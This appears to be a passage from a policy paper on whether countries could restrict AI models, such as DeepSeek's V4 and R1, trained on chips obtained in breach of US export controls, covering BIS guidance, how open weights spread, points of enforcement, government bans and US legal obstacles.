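General Prohibition 10 applies only to people who know of a breach, but the export regulations define knowledge broadly. It includes awareness of a "high probability" of a breach, and officials can infer that awareness from someone's deliberate avoidance of the facts. BIS wrote in the guidance that there was a "high probability" that making these chips had required a licence. BIS surely chose those words deliberately, because a company that has read them can no longer easily claim ignorance. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, points out that the guidance notified companies everywhere, not only in the United States. It therefore made using any Ascend chip riskier, although BIS had not proved a breach for any of them.

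BIS calls this a presumption, and tells companies to confirm with the supplier that both the design files and the finished chips were licensed. For an Ascend chip, that means asking Huawei or its distributors about American licences. BIS probably knows whether it granted any, so the presumption may be impossible to rebut in practice. The American tax on CFC goods was fairer in this respect, because a factory that had stopped using CFCs could prove it.

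Chip factories face a similar presumption that certain advanced chips are controlled. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to overcome it when BIS has not approved the chip's designer. Suppliers can sign a certificate about whether an item would come under the foreign direct product rule. BIS provides a model form but does not consider a buyer's checks complete once the certificate is signed, and the IRS's experience with letters from factories suggests that BIS is right.

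A knowledge condition would be useful in a made-with rule because a company that builds a product on another developer's model usually cannot find out which chips were used to train that model. It would be harsh to punish the company for what it could not have known. An authority could investigate the model once and publish its finding, which would put everyone on notice. It should publish evidence about that particular model, because a general inference about how Chinese companies make chips, like the one behind BIS's guidance, is a weak basis for condemning any one product.

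### Models trained or served on Ascends

The guidance applies to chips and to equipment that contains them, such as boards and servers, but does not mention models. General Prohibition 10 covers only items subject to US controls, and since the repeal of the January framework no rule clearly subjects weights trained on an Ascend chip to those controls. Published weights are outside the controls in any case. The developer may have broken the rules by training on Ascend chips, but someone who downloads the weights and runs them on a different chip is not using an Ascend.

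If a blacklisted company such as Huawei took part in the transaction, a lawyer might argue that the "any item" version of the foreign direct product rule covers unpublished weights, by treating the chips as factory equipment. That argument would be strained, and BIS wrote a separate rule for weights in 2025, which suggests that it did not think the existing rules covered them.

A cloud company that runs V4 on Ascends is using the chips, whatever hardware the model was trained on. It is less clear whether General Prohibition 10 covers the company's customers. They send and receive text without handling any chip, but the rule also covers ordering and financing, and the guidance does not discuss online services. Any breach would come from running the model on Ascends, so another company could run the same weights on lawfully bought Nvidia chips without this kind of breach.

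Current US law therefore does not restrict a model just because it was trained on chips involved in an export violation, but a made-with rule could. Huawei says its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, so a made-with rule that applied only to breaches and adopted BIS's presumption about Ascend chips could bar Flash even if DeepSeek had obtained all its Blackwells lawfully.

That would be a mistake, because if smuggled Blackwells and Chinese-designed chips both taint a model, a developer in China gains nothing by switching from the first to the second. To avoid both, it could use only Nvidia chips that it bought before the controls, bought under licence or rented lawfully, and Nvidia has stopped selling Hopper chips to China even with US approval.

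### Where the chain should stop

A determined enforcer could follow the chain in both directions almost without end. American software helps to design a chip, the chip trains a model, the model writes training text for another model, and a company uses that second model to write a program. The existing rules all stop somewhere:

| Rule | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US tax on goods made with CFCs | Chemicals used to make the product or its components | Packaging; factory cooling, unless its cost is attributable to the product |
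| Foreign direct product rule | Immediate products of American technology, and products of factories equipped with it | Later steps, unless BIS writes a rule for them |
| January 2025 control on weights | Chips used for training; private training text above the 10% minimum | Published weights and published text |
| Ascend guidance | Chips, boards, servers and assemblies | No mention of models |

Long chains are also hard to prove. Suppose an enforcer makes three independent judgements, each with 80% confidence: that somebody made a batch of chips in breach of the controls, that a developer used the batch for a particular model, and that the batch did enough of the training to exceed the minimum. The enforcer can then be only about 51% sure that the rule applies, and each further link lowers the figure.

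A made-with rule should therefore depend only on which chips trained the model and its base model, not on how those chips were made, which is a matter for the chip controls. If treaty members object to Ascends, they can add them to the list of controlled chips. An enforcer would then have to show only which type of chip was used, not how a Chinese factory made it years earlier.

The rule should cover weights derived from the model and private text that the developer generates for training. It should not cover ordinary output such as programs or translations, because millions of people may produce these with a model whose history they cannot check. For training text, drafters could use BIS's counting method but would need a much lower minimum than 10%, perhaps combined with a limit on the number of generated examples.

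### Measures and proposals in 2026

The US measures of 2026, including the proposed Remote Access Security Act, cover only chips and access to them. In the official summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, the only item that concerns model weights is the repeal of the January 2025 framework.

In the November rule, the Commerce Department wrote that it would consider "import restrictions", among other measures, against countries that tolerate evasion. This is the part of the American chip controls that most resembles the Montreal Protocol's treatment of non-parties. But the penalty would be for failing to police chips, and the summary does not single out AI models.

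In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud company might require a licence if the company used them to help train models for customers headquartered in China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. The planned model can thus make the chip subject to control, which is the reverse of how a made-with rule works. The warning also helps to explain why the legality of renting Blackwells before November 2026 is open to dispute.

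None of these measures would restrict a finished model based on the chips used to train it. One of the many other AI bills in Congress might, but the best-known proposals against Chinese models have had other grounds. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China. Moolenaar based his request for restrictions on R1's insecure code.

A ban by country of origin is much easier to enforce than a made-with rule, because the enforcer has to establish only who developed the model. It would bar V3, R1 and V4 alike. But it would do nothing to protect the chip controls, because a Chinese developer would lose access to the American market whether it trained on licensed H200s or smuggled Blackwells.

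## Open release: enforcing a rule against weights anyone can copy

An enforcer can apply a made-with rule only after working out which chips trained the model. DePue published his fingerprint analysis more than six months after DeepSeek released V4. By then, anyone who wanted the weights could have saved a copy. A state that accepted his findings could no longer stop the model from spreading, but it could still restrict how companies and public bodies used their copies and act against DeepSeek's paid services.

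### How DeepSeek's weights spread

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) invited people to "distill & commercialize freely" and said they could train other models on R1's output. The licence requires no payment or registration, so the company has no list of who copied the weights.

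On the same day, DeepSeek published six smaller models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, made by training existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on examples produced with R1. The smallest ones run on a laptop. R1 itself is about 670 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on an ordinary external disk and takes an hour and a half to transfer over a gigabit internet connection.

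On 27 January 2025, a week after the release, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted more than 500 modified versions of the R1 models on the site. Together they had 2.5 million downloads, about five times as many as DeepSeek's own files. Microsoft began offering R1 through its Azure cloud on 29 January, and Amazon followed the next day. In February the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. By September, R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, according to Scientific American. Download counts are an imperfect measure because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and nobody counts the copies shared elsewhere.

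V4 entered a market that DeepSeek already led. *The ATOM Report* (2026), an April survey of open models, found that DeepSeek accounted for 47% of tracked downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters. Both V4 models are above that size. A successor, V4.1-Flash, came out on 10 September and was updated on 17 October. It has 552 billion parameters and the same MIT licence as R1, according to Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026). V4.1-Flash is not among the six models in which DePue found a Blackwell pattern, so an enforcer who relied on his findings would have evidence only against the older versions.

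DeepSeek is less dominant among researchers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that in research papers that used a single family of models, Chinese developers accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use, with Qwen alone making up 49.9%. DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers shared the remaining 11% or so. A rule that barred only DeepSeek's models would therefore disrupt much less research than a ban on all Chinese models.

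### Where a rule could act

A rule could act at several points between the developer and the user, and most of them become less useful with time:

| Point of enforcement | Before release | In the first days | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border | Block the developer's paid services | Block some downloads from abroad | Block paid services; copies of the weights are already inside |
| Repository | Require clearance for a named developer's models | Remove the official page and slow the spread | Remove labelled copies; renamed ones remain |
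| Cloud host | Require clearance before hosting | Prevent most commercial use of very large models | Stop known models, at a cost to customers |
| Business user | Give notice that a model may be barred | Stop use before much depends on it | Require removal, if the business can trace the model |
| Government buyer | Exclude the developer from contracts | Bar the model from official systems | Order removal and allow exceptions |
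| Private copy | Nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Only the developer's own government can reliably prevent a release. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, but Brand and Lambert point out that approval would be automatic for open-source technology. A government that is not party to other countries' chip rules would have little reason to use such a power to enforce them.

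Importing states can at least prepare for a release when they have warning of it. When a US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, a state could have told cloud companies not to offer that model without clearance. That would have been two months before V4 came out, but there was no such warning about R1.

Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey an American order to remove a model. Removal would slow the spread, but people could still get the weights from ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, or from file-sharing networks. Meta had this problem in 2023, when it gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers and someone posted them publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to take down the copies, but other copies kept circulating.

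Cloud hosts are the best place to enforce a rule on very large models. V4-Pro's weights would fill about 800 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so running the model requires a server with several AI chips. Many companies would rather rent such a server or pay for a hosted version than buy their own. Chips are easier to control than files, and anyone who wants to run the weights needs chips. A year after V4-Pro's release, a state could still order Microsoft and Amazon to stop offering it and expect them to comply. It would have less success with the smaller versions of R1, which a business can run on a single office computer.

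A business may not know what its software contains. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2 model partly on a Chinese one, Kimi 2.5, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a more complicated example. Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron-7B began as an Alibaba model, which DeepSeek trained on text generated by R1 and Nvidia then trained further. If a rule counted such text, Nvidia's model could fall under it because R1 was trained on H800s, which Nvidia designed.

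Tools for tracing modified versions of a model can help, but they rarely establish its origin on their own. Chang and colleagues compared the weights of 22 Nvidia models that had documented Qwen ancestry with a catalogue of 184 models. Qwen models made up 20.9% of the closest matches, compared with 12.0% of the catalogue. This tendency is clear across the group but too weak to establish the ancestry of any particular model. The researchers treat similarity as a reason to investigate, because models can also resemble each other when their developers used similar designs or data.

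### Restrictions that governments have tried

Governments have restricted DeepSeek many times, mostly because of its handling of data. Within days of R1's release, Italy's data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The order did not affect the weights, so a user in Milan could still run R1 on a private computer. This would send no data to China and so would not raise the authority's main concern.

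South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek's app withdrawn from stores in February 2025, and stores restored it in April after the company made changes. South Korea, Taiwan and Australia also restricted DeepSeek on government computers. A company can correct its privacy policy, but it cannot change which chips it used to train an existing model.

Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed similar bans, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025) gave employees until 12 February to delete any application "developed by DeepSeek". The order cited possible access by the Chinese government and security flaws, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning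 use of Deepseek*. Its wording does not seem to cover R1 running on Microsoft's servers. Similarly, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the company did not let employees use DeepSeek's app, although it was selling access to R1.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further in 2026, ordering federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order is dated 24 July but appeared in the Federal Register on 20 October. The order excludes national security systems and lets agencies request exceptions.

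DHS based the order on Chinese law, the location of DeepSeek's servers, the data its services collect and flaws in its iPhone app. It also said the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". None of the reported grounds involves chips. The concerns about servers and data do not apply to a copy on an agency's own computer, since DeepSeek would have no access to it, but a concern about flaws in the model would apply wherever it ran.

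The order's phrase about third-party products may be hard to apply. Brand and Lambert write that it is unclear how the order applies to retrained versions of DeepSeek's models, or to models trained on their output, which include some of Nvidia's. Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) describes third-party versions as hard to track. A made-with rule would face this problem in every company, while the DHS order leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

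As of mid-October 2026, the US had neither put DeepSeek on its trade blacklist nor generally banned Chinese open models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). An interagency panel had approved the listing, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A listing would not have stopped anyone from using DeepSeek's published weights.

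One official complaint does concern an input. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. Bot Mutiny reports the accusation and notes that the DHS order does not cite it.

Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill comes closest to an import ban on models. His *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would prohibit importing AI "technology or intellectual property developed or produced in" China. Hawley's office said the bill would protect American economic superiority and called DeepSeek "data-harvesting".

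The Hawley bill would have prohibited Americans from downloading R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, according to TechInformed (2025). It defined intellectual property to include any copyrighted work that could contribute to AI capabilities, which, taken literally, would cover a Chinese research paper. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that the bill could harm American technology more than protect it.

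The import ban in Hawley's bill would have been badly suited to open weights even if Congress had passed it quickly. The ban was to start 180 days after enactment, but R1 had hundreds of modified versions within a week of its release. Because the bill prohibits importing, it would not have covered copies already on American servers when the ban took effect. LegiList's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) shows no action on the bill since it was referred to committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

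### The ban on Kaspersky software

The United States has already driven Kaspersky's antivirus software, which the company sold to millions of people, out of its market because the company was based in Russia. In September 2017 DHS ordered civilian agencies to find and remove the software. Congress then passed a ban, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2018. According to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, the DHS directive also led to the 2018 supply-chain security statute, which DHS later used against DeepSeek.

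In June 2024 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to private customers. Kaspersky had to stop selling to new American customers on 20 July and stop sending updates on 29 September. The department argued that the Russian government could compel the company to hand over data or misuse its access to customers' computers, but did not have to prove that this had happened. People who kept using the software faced no penalty.

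The ban worked quickly. Kaspersky began closing its American business in July and transferred customers to another company's antivirus program. Antivirus software needs constant updates to recognise new threats, so the government could soon make existing copies nearly useless by acting against a single supplier, without searching anyone's computer.

A downloaded copy of R1 runs without DeepSeek's help, so it will work as well in 2030 as it did in 2025, though few people may want it by then. DeepSeek's new models are the nearest equivalent to Kaspersky's antivirus updates, and a state could keep each new release off American cloud services. That might gradually reduce DeepSeek's importance, but the enforcer would have to find out which chips were used to develop each model. The Kaspersky ban required no such check because it depended on the company's nationality, which did not change from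 one version to the next.

### Published weights in American law

The United States would face legal obstacles if it tried to bar published weights because of the chips used to train them. Much of its trade law was written for physical goods. In *ClearCorrect* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents, has power only over material things. The case concerned digital models of teeth that a company in Pakistan had sent to Texas over the internet. The ruling interprets one statute, but it suggests that an agency would need clear authority from Congress to treat a download as an import.

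The president could try to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions and of the 2024 order against Kaspersky. But the Act does not let the president restrict imports or exports of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. Congress added this exemption so that sanctions would not stop books, films and similar works from crossing borders. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the exemption to temporarily block restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

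It is unsettled whether the exemption covers model weights. People can publish and study weights as they would a document, but most want them for their function, as with antivirus software. The Treasury's sanctions rules exempt only works that are already finished at the time of the transaction. Published weights would meet that condition, but an online service that writes new answers for each customer probably would not. The exemption might therefore protect the free weights but not the paid service.

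Congress could avoid the exemption with a new law, as it did in 2024 when it required TikTok's owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld that law on 17 January 2025, three days before R1 came out, mainly because of the risk that China would obtain data about Americans. This reasoning would support a law against DeepSeek's app, but would give much less support to a law against running a copy of R1 on an American company's server.

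The First Amendment, which protects free speech, would also apply to a new law. When the government required licences to publish encryption software in the 1990s, academics challenged the rules in court. A federal appeals court ruled in *Junger* in 2000 that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case, since nobody writes them by hand or can read them as a programmer reads code. DeepSeek probably could not claim the protection, as a foreign company operating abroad, but its American users might, because the Supreme Court has since 1965 recognised a right to receive publications from abroad.

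A court could uphold a ban even if weights are protected as speech. In *Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the government to regulate what the program did. Under the same approach, the government would have to show that a ban on weights served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Protecting the chip controls would probably count as an important interest, but it would be harder to show that banning free copies served that interest, because the developer earns nothing directly from them.

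### The force of a ban against a free product

The economic objection to a made-with rule for open models can be set out in four steps:

1. The rule protects chip controls by making it less profitable to evade them.
2. It lowers profits by taking away the developer's sales in member states.
3. A developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose.
4. The rule therefore does little to discourage such a developer from using forbidden chips.

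The third step is wrong about DeepSeek, which publishes its weights but also sells online access to its models. Dolphin Research (2026), in an analysis on the Chinese site Huxiu, puts DeepSeek's sales at an annual rate of 6.7 billion yuan, or nearly $1 billion. Brand and Lambert cite estimates that DeepSeek keeps up to 90% of the price of each token after the cost of running the model. If a quarter of its sales came from member states, a ban on the service could cost it up to 1.5 billion yuan a year in gross profit. The true share may be much smaller, but a ban would still be a real penalty, and a state could impose it without recalling any copies of the weights.

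The step is closer to the truth when other companies host the model. Microsoft and Amazon owe DeepSeek nothing under the MIT licence when they offer R1. A hosting ban would hurt them and their customers, and it might even help DeepSeek if its own service remained available, because the hosts compete with it. Some other developers would lose income from a ban, even if they had published their weights. Dolphin Research describes a business in which a developer lets a foreign cloud company host its model and takes a share of the revenue, and gives Moonshot's distribution of Kimi K3 through Amazon as an example.

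The second step leaves out a company's standing. Widespread use of a free model attracts engineers, investors and future customers. According to Dolphin Research, investors value DeepSeek at about 75 times its annual sales, so they must be paying mainly for what they expect from later models. A public finding that the company had relied on smuggled chips might worry them if it threatened those models' access to foreign markets. But it might also improve the company's reputation in China, where some people would admire it for getting around American controls.

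Procurement gives a state some influence beyond its own purchases. An American software company that sells to federal agencies now has a reason to keep DeepSeek out of all its products, because maintaining a separate version for the government costs money. Dolphin Research expects the DHS order to cut DeepSeek off from many medium-sized and large American customers for this reason. But a supplier that ran the free weights on its own servers paid DeepSeek nothing, so when it drops the model, the model's use falls more than DeepSeek's income.

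These replies don't fully answer the objection. Factories that used CFCs to wash circuit boards for export depended on foreign buyers, so the threat of losing those sales could have changed how they worked. DeepSeek has a large home market as well as foreign customers, and it may value a more capable model for its own sake. If Blackwells let it finish that model months earlier, it might accept losing some foreign subscriptions. A rule would probably do much more to discourage companies that depend on foreign customers than those with wealthy backers or support from their own government.

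States could therefore bar the developer's paid service but let independent hosts run the published weights. The developer would lose the revenue, while users would keep most of the benefit. Such a rule would also avoid most of the constitutional difficulty, because states would not have to suppress a publication. But the model would keep spreading, and the developer would keep any standing it gained as a result. Members would also be using a product of the evasion they were trying to prevent, which might make the rule look insincere.

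### Openness as a source of evidence

Publishing V4's weights also made it harder for DeepSeek to keep its chips secret, because DePue could not have found the Blackwell fingerprint without them. Other researchers can repeat his test for as long as copies of the weights survive. Even if DeepSeek deleted its own page, it could not recall the copies other people have already downloaded.

A made-with rule could cut off this evidence if it led developers to stop publishing their weights. The public would then lose the models and the means of checking how developers made them. The 2025 US control exempted published weights, which gave developers a reason to publish. A made-with rule that applied equally to published and private weights would remove that incentive and make publishing riskier, because published weights could reveal a violation.

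However, if DeepSeek closed its models, it would lose the outside developers who adapt them and build tools for them. Its service would then be its only foreign product, and a paid service is easier to block than a free file. Closing the weights would bring in no sales in member states for a company that has already lost access to their markets.

A developer could also release its model's weights and still hide which chips it used. It could create the starting weights on an ordinary processor or a lawful AI chip and then train on Blackwells. Overwriting the spare rows in the vocabulary table after training would remove the clearest traces, though fainter ones might remain in the other weights. Any developer can now learn from DePue's publication what to avoid, so the fingerprint is likely to be most useful for models released before November 2026, whether or not states adopt a rule.

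States could still reward openness. They could presume that a large closed model from a non-party was made with controlled chips, and accept published weights and training logs as part of a rebuttal. They could also ask for checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and have an independent inspector rerun a short stretch of training to check the results against the logs. A developer worried about competitors could give this material to the inspector in confidence. Lawful developers would then have a reason to keep publishing. A developer that had used smuggled chips would have to fake records detailed enough to pass the inspector's test.
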